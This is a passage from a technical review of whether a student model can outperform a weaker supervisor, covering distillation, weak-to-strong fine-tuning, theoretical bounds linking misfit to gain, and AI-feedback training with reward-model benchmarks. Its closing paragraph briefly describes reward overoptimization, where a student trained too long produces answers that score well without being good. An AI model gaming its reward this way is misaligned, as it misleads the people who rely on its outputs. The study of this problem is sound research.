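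In a similar case, *Baby Llama*, Timiryasov and Tastet (2023) trained two teachers, of 360 million and 705 million parameters, on 10 million words, and then a student of 58 million parameters on the same text. The student outscored both teachers on most of the language tests that needed no further training. It also beat the teachers' combined output on 12 of 17 such tests, so a vote between the teachers can't fully explain the result. Half of the student's training loss came from the true text. Timiryasov and Tastet warn that the result may not carry over to large models, which have far more training text for each parameter.

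Two newer studies used larger models and more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, repeated several times. The best single model had a loss of 3.57 on new text, and eight models combined had a loss of 3.32. A student trained to imitate the eight, no larger than one of them, reached 3.36 and so kept 83% of the gain. Even a student with a single teacher of the same size beat that teacher, as long as the training mixed the teacher's text with real text. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which such a student combines the patterns its teacher learned with others it picks up from its own random starting point.

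These results don't contradict Proposition 1, because averaging models' predictions can lower loss without raising accuracy. Suppose one model gives the true next words in two sentences probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each has an average loss of 1.20. Averaging their probabilities gives both words 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.69, but a student that samples from this average still picks the right word half the time, as often as each model does.

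*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) found smaller gains with models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved the student's accuracy on 15 tests by an average of 1.5%, compared with training the same student without a teacher. A weaker teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, improved it by 1.3%. Mixing in real text generally worked better than training on the teacher's probabilities alone, so these students too had a source of correct answers besides their teacher.

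Averaging does explain one limit of the older method. Furlanello and colleagues trained several generations of students in a row and combined their predictions. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that combining students this way works less well than combining networks trained independently from scratch. Each generation learns from the one before, which probably makes their errors more alike and so harder to average out.

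### Finding supervisors that differ

With language models, this method needs supervisors that make different errors, and extra copies of one model don't provide them. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of a model discussed questions and agreed on an answer, but they were no more accurate than that model's independent answers pooled together. A group of different models can't beat a member that is clearly better if the members share their biases. The best model varied by subject, though, and was impossible to know in advance.

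A weaker model can still be useful if its errors differ from those of other models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that in a team of forecasting models, Grok 4 was the third most accurate but the hardest to replace, and that adding a model like this worked better than taking more samples from the strongest one. Models with such different errors may be scarce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors, which means that combining three models is little better than using one.

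Long answers add another problem, because a low temperature favors the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most common final answer. Suppose 60% of the supervisors' solutions begin with one method, which leads equally often to 12 and to 15, while the other 40% begin with another method and always reach 18. The most common final answer is 18, but a student that picks the most likely token at each step would begin with the first method and end up with 12 or 15. Sampling many full solutions and choosing the most common final answer avoids this, but takes more compute.

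The developer can also let the supervisors vote and use the result without training a student. A student that learned the vote perfectly would perform only as well as the vote, though it would cost less to run.

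## The case that the student already knows more than it is taught

Averaging supervisors' answers can't supply a skill they all lack. A pretrained student may already have that skill, because its pretraining covered far more material than the supervisors' labels do. On this view, the labels only have to show which of the student's abilities the task calls for.

Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gets 70% right. A large model that has trained on millions of reviews can already tell praise from criticism. It only needs to learn to sort the reviews this way, rather than by genre or length. The small model's labels match praise and criticism much better than they match genre, so they may be enough to identify the task. Burns and colleagues write that developers "simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows".

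### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained, with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of ten million. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for one part of the data and used it to label another part. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, using only the small model's labels.

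They ran this procedure on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two answers from an assistant a person had preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT's own reward models. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely:

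| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

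If the student's own knowledge produces the gain, larger students should recover more of the gap. They did on the language datasets, but on chess the share recovered fell as the student grew. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop. Some students with much weaker supervisors even solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning, so in those cases fine-tuning on the weak labels hid ability the student already had.

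Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the weak model and the final student, and had each model train the next larger one. On chess, accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. This method brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none in reward modelling.

The researchers suggest that the results in reward modelling were poor because pretrained models may not represent the task clearly. Ordinary text seldom involves judging which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. They therefore trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, both good and bad, before giving it the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. The conversations contained no information about the ratings, so the improvement is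 some evidence that the student had relevant knowledge that training on the weak labels alone did not bring out.

### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's label even where the student's own answer was better. Burns and colleagues weakened this pull by mixing the student's answer into the label. For a yes-or-no question, the student trains towards

target = (1 − α) · w + α · s,

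where w is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", s is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0, and α is the weight on the student's answer.

At each training step, the student first outputs a probability of "yes" for every question in a batch. The program rounds the higher half of these probabilities up to 1 and the lower half down to 0, because about half of the correct answers in the datasets are "yes". It then computes the target for each question and moves the student towards it. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

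Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3 and reverse its answer. With α at 0.75 and the student's 0.8 rounded to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

Once α passes 0.5, even a fully confident label from the supervisor can't move the target to the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's answer. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The labels can still change the student's answers before that point, but afterwards training mostly reinforces the answers the student already gives. This fits the idea that the labels serve to identify the task.

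With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with it. On some datasets it did little or lowered accuracy, including those where larger models do worse even when they train on correct labels. If a student is confidently wrong, the loss makes it more confident. The rounding step also needs a known share of "yes" answers, which open-ended writing doesn't have.

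### Measuring the gain by disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two still disagree after training. They call this disagreement the "misfit". The result covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is.

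Let g(x) be the true answer to question x, w(x) the supervisor's and s(x) the student's. The distance between any two of these functions is their average squared difference:

d(a, b) = E[ (a(x) − b(x))² ].

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if developers freeze the network and train only its last, linear layer.
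- The set contains the truth, g.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor. In geometry this is called a projection, like the point on a floor directly below a lamp.

The supervisor itself may lie outside the set. To compare its error with the student's, write w − g as (w − s) + (s − g) and square it:

d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2 · E[ (g − s)(s − w) ].

The result follows if the last term isn't negative. To show this, move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, to s + t(g − s). This function is a weighted average of s and g, so convexity guarantees that it is in the set. Its distance from the supervisor is

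d(s, w) + 2t · E[ (g − s)(s − w) ] + t² · d(s, g).

Because s is already the closest function to the supervisor, this can't be smaller than d(s, w). The last two terms together are therefore at least zero. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves 2 · E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. Dropping this term from the first equation gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w).

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

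An invented example shows where the gain comes from. A taxi costs £1 per kilometre, and the student can learn only rules that make the fare proportional to distance. For trips of 1 and 2 kilometres, the supervisor predicts £1 and £3, an average squared error of 0.50. The closest proportional rule is £1.40 per kilometre, so the student predicts £1.40 and £2.80. Its average squared difference from the supervisor's predictions, the misfit, is 0.10, and its error against the true fares is 0.40. The error fell because the student could not reproduce the supervisor's uneven pricing, and the rest remained because a proportional rule can still overcharge.

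If the supervisor had charged £1.40 per kilometre for both trips, the student would have matched it exactly, so the misfit would be zero and the student would gain nothing. This is the imitation limit, a special case of the theorem. To outperform its supervisor, a student must be able to represent the truth but not all of the supervisor's mistakes.

Disagreement therefore isn't valuable in itself. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the student's accuracy fell by roughly the amount of the misfit. The larger model isn't always the better one. With little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one and lost accuracy as the student.

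Real students only approximately meet the theorem's conditions. A second version covers a student that can only get close to the truth and trains on a limited number of examples, but it adds error terms. On simulated data and three sets of molecular measurements, the gain roughly matched the misfit. But on one of the molecular sets, Lipop, all eight students had higher average errors than the simple formula predicts, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For the best student, the formula gives 0.90, but the measured error was 1.07. The formula still ranked that student first, so it may be more useful for choosing between supervisors than for predicting exact errors.

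### Extending the result to language models

Language models mostly train with cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the proof to a wider family of losses that includes the KL divergence. In their version,

H(g, s) ≤ H(g, w) − KL(s ‖ w),

where H is the cross-entropy with the true probabilities. This holds when the student minimises the reverse KL divergence, with its own output first. Ordinary fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels uses the forward direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover Burns and colleagues' basic method. A lower cross-entropy also need not mean more correct answers.

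The convexity condition is a problem too, because the probabilities that a standard classifier can produce don't form a convex set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by averaging the outputs of k classifiers that share one frozen network. The inequality then holds up to an error that vanishes as k grows, and in their experiments about 100 classifiers were enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a more general inequality with an extra term. When the set is convex, that term can't be positive, so the original theorem follows.

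Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, approach the same question from the other side and ask how large the gain can be. For classification, they prove that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most

C · √KL(w ‖ s),

where C is a constant. A student that hardly disagrees with its supervisor can be neither much better nor much worse. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces this same disagreement, so it lowers the maximum possible gain as it proceeds. The theorem doesn't require convexity, but it also doesn't say whether a particular disagreement helps or hurts. That depends on which mistakes the student fails to copy.

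### Why some mistakes are hard to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student's own representation of which texts are similar can make its supervisor's mistakes hard to copy. The paper distinguishes "pseudolabel correction", in which the student is more accurate than its supervisor on the examples the supervisor labelled, from "coverage expansion", in which the student also does well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

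In one example, the supervisor is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight to those two words and no others. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and has no basis for judging the reviews the rule leaves unlabeled. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text, can't easily separate those two words from the rest of the review.

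The rule labels a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time" as positive, which is wrong, but it correctly labels a paraphrase that says "a horrible waste of time" as negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't agree with both labels. If the wrongly labelled reviews have plenty of correctly labelled paraphrases, copying the mistakes would make the student disagree with many correct labels, so it fits the labels better overall by ignoring the mistakes.

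Lang and colleagues turn this into a condition called "expansion". Consider reviews that are all in fact negative, and let U be a set of correctly labelled ones that the student gets right. Let N(U) be the set of their paraphrases. For every sufficiently large U, the condition requires

P( N(U) | wrong label ) > c · P( U | correct label ).

Suppose c is 0.8 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews. The paraphrases of those reviews must then make up more than 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. A student that always treats paraphrases alike gets these right too, against the supervisor's label. If the supervisor's error rate is α, the theorem limits such a student's error to

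(disagreement with the supervisor) + α · (1 − 1.5c),

provided that the student fits the labels reasonably well. Without the expansion condition, the limit would be the disagreement plus the whole of α. A more general version of the theorem needs the student to treat only most paraphrases alike.

The researchers tested this on IMDb film reviews. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs:

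| True class of the review | Rule's error | Student's error where the rule gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Random guessing would give a 50% error on the unlabelled reviews, so coverage expansion occurred in both classes. Pseudolabel correction occurred only for the negative reviews. A sharper form of the theorem predicted this difference, with c measured at 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. It bounded the student's error at 5% on the negative reviews and 37% on the positive ones, and the latter is no improvement on the rule. These values of c are estimates from a limited number of trained students, because finding the true value is computationally infeasible.

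This goes further than the vote described in the previous section, because the rule made its mistakes consistently and no other supervisor could outvote it. The student corrected those mistakes because its pretrained representation grouped the mislabeled reviews with others that had correct labels.

Some training examples are more useful for this than others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the expansion condition and identifies "overlap" examples as useful ones. These contain both a pattern simple enough for the supervisor and a harder one that only the student can use. For example, a review might call a film "horrible" and also mock it with subtle irony. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of the word "horrible", and the student can learn from that label that such irony signals a negative review. It can then classify ironic reviews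 that contain neither of the rule's words.

### What pretraining contributes

These theories assume that the student has the better representation. Later work examines what pretraining has to supply and how training on a supervisor's labels uses it.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) divide a task into an easy part and a hard part. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly simple to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in any language. A small supervisor can learn the vocabulary and pass it on to the student, which already has the reasoning from pretraining.

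In their mathematical model, the correct answer is the sum of two functions:

y = f(x · e) + h(x · r),

where e and r are directions in the space of inputs that stand for the easy and the hard skill. The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one step of training on correct labels. It picks up direction e but not r, because the hard function gives too faint a signal. The student starts with weights that already point partly along r. After one step on the supervisor's labels, its weights point partly along both directions, although the labels taught it nothing about r.

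This shows that the student can combine the two skills, but not that its error is lower. The result also covers only a single step, and Moniri and Hassani warn that training for too long could make the student forget the hard skill.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze training over many steps and assume less prior knowledge. Pretraining has not identified the relevant feature for their student, but it has made the feature much easier to find by narrowing the search from the input's d dimensions to a smaller space of s dimensions. They prove that the number of training examples the student needs grows in proportion to s^1.5, whatever the size of d. If pretraining narrows 10,000 dimensions to 100, the student needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

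The student in this theory also keeps features it learned for other tasks, while standard fine-tuning damages features similar to the new one. The two methods differ in how they draw training examples as well as in who provides the labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' source. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the student can locate the target feature more precisely than its supervisor's errors allow. It therefore explains how a student quickly learns its supervisor's speciality while remaining more broadly capable, but not how it becomes better than its supervisor at that speciality.

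The most direct test of pretraining's role is to vary only the pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The students were 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Supervisors with about 1 billion parameters labelled which answer in each pair was more helpful or less harmful. The researchers used these labels to train a linear classifier on top of each frozen student.

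The earliest pretraining checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later checkpoints improved until they outperformed it, and then levelled off. Since the architecture and the labels stayed the same, the change must have come from pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could separate right answers from wrong ones inside each copy of the model. This separability predicted the student's final score better than the pretraining loss did. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on the same frozen networks.

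Their theory explains the pattern by treating the correct solution as a direction, and pretraining as a search for the main direction in unlabelled data. A student that starts from a random direction doesn't find the solution even with correct labels, but one that starts close enough moves towards it until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress. The proof guarantees this only up to a starting distance of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the solution, depending on the network, but in simulations about 50 degrees could be close enough.

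A student can outperform its teacher without pretraining. Furlanello and colleagues' image networks had none, and they beat teachers of the same design. Moniri and Hassani show a purely statistical way this can happen, using linear models trained with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty keeps a model from fitting random noise in its data. If the teacher's penalty was too small, the teacher has fitted some noise, and a student with its own penalty can remove part of it. If the teacher's penalty was ideal or too large, a student with the same kind of penalty can't outperform it. A student can outperform an ideally tuned teacher only if the student's penalty is smaller in a direction close to the true coefficients, and pretraining is one way to find such a direction.

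### Elicitation or learning

If pretraining supplies the skill, the supervisor has arguably taught the student nothing. The labels only prompted the student to use what it already knew, and it's hardly surprising that a strong model beat a weak one. Burns and colleagues' results give this objection some support. On seven language tasks, they put five examples with the weak supervisor's labels into the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For the largest students, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, and sometimes better. Five labels, some of them possibly wrong, can't teach a new skill. The objection is even stronger for the chess students that were less accurate after fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels than the same model was without it.

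Other results suggest that training on weak labels does more than a prompt does. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the strong model's internal activations, and it reached 72% on a group of language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had changed the model's internal representation so that the correct answers were easier to read off, which closed 60% of the gap between the first classifier and full fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues also found that students scored below their supervisors before training and above them afterwards.

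A student can also have what it needs to learn a task it doesn't yet know. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier that gets 56.6% of its test pictures right, to supervise two DINO networks. These had been pretrained on pictures without labels, so they had to learn the category names from AlexNet. They reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%. Their pretraining had given them features that separated the categories better than AlexNet did.

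"Elicitation" therefore covers a range of cases. At one end, the student can already do the task and a prompt would be enough. At the other, it has useful features, but they are connected to the task only by training on the supervisor's labels. This second case is learning in any ordinary sense, although the student's advantage over its supervisor still comes from pretraining.

The objection changes the explanation for the student's success but not the answer to Xiao and Zhu's question. A student that combines its own knowledge with a weaker supervisor's labels still outperforms that supervisor. A developer with no correct labels therefore gets a better model than the supervisor, whichever of the two supplied the skill.

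The objection does limit how far the method can go. If the supervisor only brings out skills the student learned in pretraining, the student can't gain much beyond those skills. Training on the easy version of a skill also doesn't always bring out the hard one. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with rating cutoffs from 800 to 1300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

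## The case that judging an answer is easier than writing one

The methods described so far train the student towards answers its supervisor gave. Xiao and Zhu ask their question about AI feedback, in which the student writes the answers and the supervisor only judges them. If the supervisor judges answers better than it writes them, it might train a student to write better answers than its own.

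### How AI feedback changes the student

The student has usually had some fine-tuning already, so its answers are at least sensible. It writes two or more answers to each prompt. The supervisor, here called the judge, gets the prompt and a pair of answers numbered 1 and 2, and the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" serve as its preference. The order of the answers can sway a model, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran every pair through the judge in both orders and averaged the results. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF is the same method with human feedback.)

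A reward model then learns to turn these preferences into scores. Lee and colleagues point out that this step is itself a kind of distillation, but it copies the supervisor's judgement rather than its writing. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the student to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the student during training, and π₀ is the reference model, normally the student as it was before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the student for moving away from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

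The best possible student under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't change the first part, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best student is π*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

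So the trained student's distribution is its starting distribution, reweighted by the rewards. The formula doesn't include the judge's own probability of writing each answer, which is what the student would be trained to match in distillation. Suppose a student gives the right answer 20% of the time, and the judge scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.5, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the student is now right 65% of the time. If the judge had reversed the scores, the student would be right only 3% of the time. If the student had started with zero probability of giving the right answer, no reward could have raised it.

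### Choosing between two answers

A simpler example shows how little the judge needs to know. Suppose that on every question the student is right half the time, and that it draws two answers independently. Both are right 25% of the time, both are wrong 25% of the time, and exactly one is right in the remaining 50%. If the judge picks the right one in 70% of those mixed pairs, the selected answers are right

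0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60%

of the time. A student that learned to answer like this would score 60%, even if the judge would get only 40% when answering alone. The judge's own score plays no part in the calculation.

In general, if the student is right with probability p and the judge picks correctly from mixed pairs with probability q, selection changes the student's score by

p · (1 − p) · (2q − 1).

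A judge therefore raises the student's accuracy whenever it does better than a coin toss, and lowers it when it does worse. The gain is largest when the student is right half the time. A student that is right only 5% of the time would reach just 6.9% with the same judge, because few of its pairs would contain a right answer. The student's answers to the same question also have to vary. If it always got half of the questions right and always got the other half wrong, there would be no mixed pairs, and the judge couldn't help.

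Repeating the procedure takes the student from 60% to about 70%, and then higher, as long as the judge still picks correctly from 70% of mixed pairs on every question. But the judge may instead be consistent on each question, always preferring the right answer on 70% of the questions and a wrong one on the rest. In that case the first round still gives 60%, but further rounds push the student towards a limit of 70%, which is still far above the judge's own 40%.

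### Whether models judge better than they write

The argument depends on q being high enough on questions the judge can't reliably answer. This is plausible for some tasks, such as factoring, where checking a proposed factor of a large number takes one division but finding one may take a very long search. It is less clear for language models in general. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed measuring the gaps between a model's abilities to write answers, to tell good ones from bad, and to criticise them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models were often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad.

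Benchmarks for reward models show at least that a model's skill at judging answers can differ from its skill at writing them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which Xiao and Zhu cite for their optimistic answer, tested more than 80 models on choosing the better of two answers. A specialised 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.0%, while a 70-billion-parameter general chat model from the same family scored 75.4%.

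Lambert and colleagues did not train any student models on the judges' feedback, and they call linking the scores to usefulness in training "a crucial next step". Some of their results count against Xiao and Zhu's suggestion of using ready-made language models as reward models, since the best open chat models scored well below specialised reward models.

The benchmark also contains cases where a judge would make the student worse. In one set, each of the 134 pairs contains a good answer and a well-written answer to a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B, one of the five best models overall, picked the good answer in only 31.3% of these pairs. By the formula above, a judge with that accuracy would reduce a student's accuracy from 50% to about 41%.

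*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test, with mostly new questions written by people and, in most categories, one right answer among four. Another specialised model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, the highest score. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 76.5, although both are far better at writing answers. In mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and the specialised model 77.6, probably because judging a mathematical answer often requires solving the problem, so skill at writing answers helps.

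A judging method can also depend on writing skill by design. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter judge first writes its own answer, then uses it as a reference for criticising the others. The reweighting formula still holds, but its rewards now depend on how well the judge writes.

### Students that beat their own judge

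Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model they used from Google's PaLM 2 family, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. People then compared the trained student's answers with those of the same student before reinforcement learning:

| Task | Judge | Trained student preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | PaLM 2 L, much larger than the student | 71% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the student | 68% |
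| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS, scoring each answer directly | 74% |
| Helpful conversation | PaLM 2 L | 63% |
| Helpful conversation | The untrained student itself, scoring each answer directly | 66% |

Students trained on human preferences won 73% of the comparisons for summaries and 64% for conversation, not significantly different from the results with the large judge. The trained students tended to write longer answers, which people may favour, but the students stayed ahead after a correction for length.

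Most of these rows compare the student with the same model before training, so they don't show whether it outperformed its judge. The last row does, because there the untrained student was also the judge. In 66% of cases, people preferred the trained student's answers to the judge's own. Training that model on its own answers without scores would, on average, have changed nothing, so the scores must have added information that the answers alone lacked. But this result is about which answers people find more helpful, and is weak evidence about tasks where the judge can't recognise a right answer.

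The same-size judge for summaries agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, even though Lee and colleagues measured this on pairs where people had a clear preference. The large judge agreed on 78.0%. Yet the two students' results, 68% and 71%, were not significantly different. The two-answer example suggests one reason, since a judge only has to do better than chance to be useful. A reward model trained on many labels can also average out some of their random errors. Accuracy still matters, because when Lee and colleagues trained two students that differed only in how well their labels matched human preferences, the one with better labels won significantly more often.

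### Preference labels from a very small model

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a much smaller judge, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They took about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful and harmless answer. OPT-125M learned from some of these human labels and then labelled the remaining pairs. Student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters were trained on its labels. A separate large reward model scored them about as high as, or higher than, the same students trained on human labels. In a check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 also rated the two kinds of student about equally.

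The size of the judge made little difference. For a student with 1.3 billion parameters, labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave nearly the same results. OPT-125M sometimes judged better than GPT-4, but GPT-4 was only prompted, while the smaller models were trained on human labels for this task.

This looks much better than the results of Burns and colleagues, whose students usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap in reward modelling. Tao and Li argue that the student's answers are a better measure than accuracy at predicting human preferences, because those preferences are unreliable. When OPT-125M's label differed from the human one, the large reward model's choice matched OPT-125M's in 44.3% of cases. Most of the differences between OPT-125M's labels and the human ones were on answers of similar quality, where a wrong choice matters little.

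One of their own checks suggests that the labels mattered less than the headline result implies. OPT-125M agreed with people on 60.6% of the pairs. Tao and Li split its labels by whether people agreed, and trained a student on each part:

| Labels used for training | Student's score | Gain over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only those that matched the human labels | 4.78 | 2.56 |
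| Only those that contradicted the human labels | 4.01 | 1.79 |

Training on labels that contradicted the human choice every time still produced more than two thirds of the full gain. The answers in the pairs came from the dataset rather than the student, and training began by fine-tuning the student to copy the ones OPT-125M preferred. Even in the contradicted pairs, the answers OPT-125M preferred averaged 5.17 on the large reward model's scale, while the untrained student scored about 2.2. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from copying decent answers, regardless of which one the judge picked.

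The study also compares AI labels with human labels, not the student with its judge. A model with 13 billion parameters presumably writes better than one with 125 million even before any training on the feedback, so outperforming OPT-125M would prove little about the feedback.

### More recent judges

AI feedback has since spread well beyond this kind of labelling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers now use model judges with rubrics, or lists of criteria, to provide rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't check. A 2026 statistical review with the same main title reports that AI feedback can match human feedback in summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. But it treats the judge as a stand-in for people, and warns that the judge's bias can affect what the student learns.

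Malik and colleagues used reward models for training, which the original RewardBench had not done. Scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with results when a reward model picked the best of several finished answers. The scores were a less complete guide to results from reinforcement learning, because a reward model built on a different line of models from the student could make the student much worse. A developer who picks the top-scoring judge therefore won't necessarily get the best student. This complicates the simple argument, in which only the judge's accuracy matters.

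### Copying a strong model instead

Sharma and colleagues raise the more basic objection that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from a poor choice of comparison. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned a student model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The improvement might come from the feedback or simply from bringing in GPT-4.

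To separate the two, the researchers took one set of prompts and trained several open models in different ways. One group copied GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. Another copied GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of them and received GPT-4's feedback on the rest. A third copied GPT-4's answers to all of them. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older model, GPT-3.

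Feedback raised most students' win rates by more than 10 percentage points compared with copying GPT-3.5 alone. But students that simply copied GPT-4 did as well as the students trained with feedback, or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude replacing GPT-4 gave similar results. Using the same model to give feedback and grade the final answers should have favoured the students trained on its preferences, although models may also favour answers that resemble their own.

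Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a simulation of 100 answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One student copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of its own answers, in which the better answer is always correctly marked, and ends up with the reweighted distribution described above. The first student scores higher because the second student's pairs contain almost no answers as good as the teacher's.

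Training a model on preferences between better answers may not be enough either. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters had a win rate of 45.0% after training on preferences between its own answers, and 47.6% when the answers came from Mistral 7B, a better model. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. The student's pretraining mattered far more than which model wrote the answers.

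These results are good evidence that a developer with access to a much better writer should start by copying it. They are weaker evidence about whether a student can outperform its supervisor, because the students in the study wrote worse answers than GPT-4 did. Copying helps little when the supervisor writes no better than the student, but feedback still helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where both were the same model. Sharma and colleagues also say that feedback could beat copying if the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher usually does and the judge recognises them.

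### When the score rises and quality falls

Even with a good judge, training can go on for too long. The reward only estimates quality, so a student trained on it for long enough will produce answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward overoptimization.

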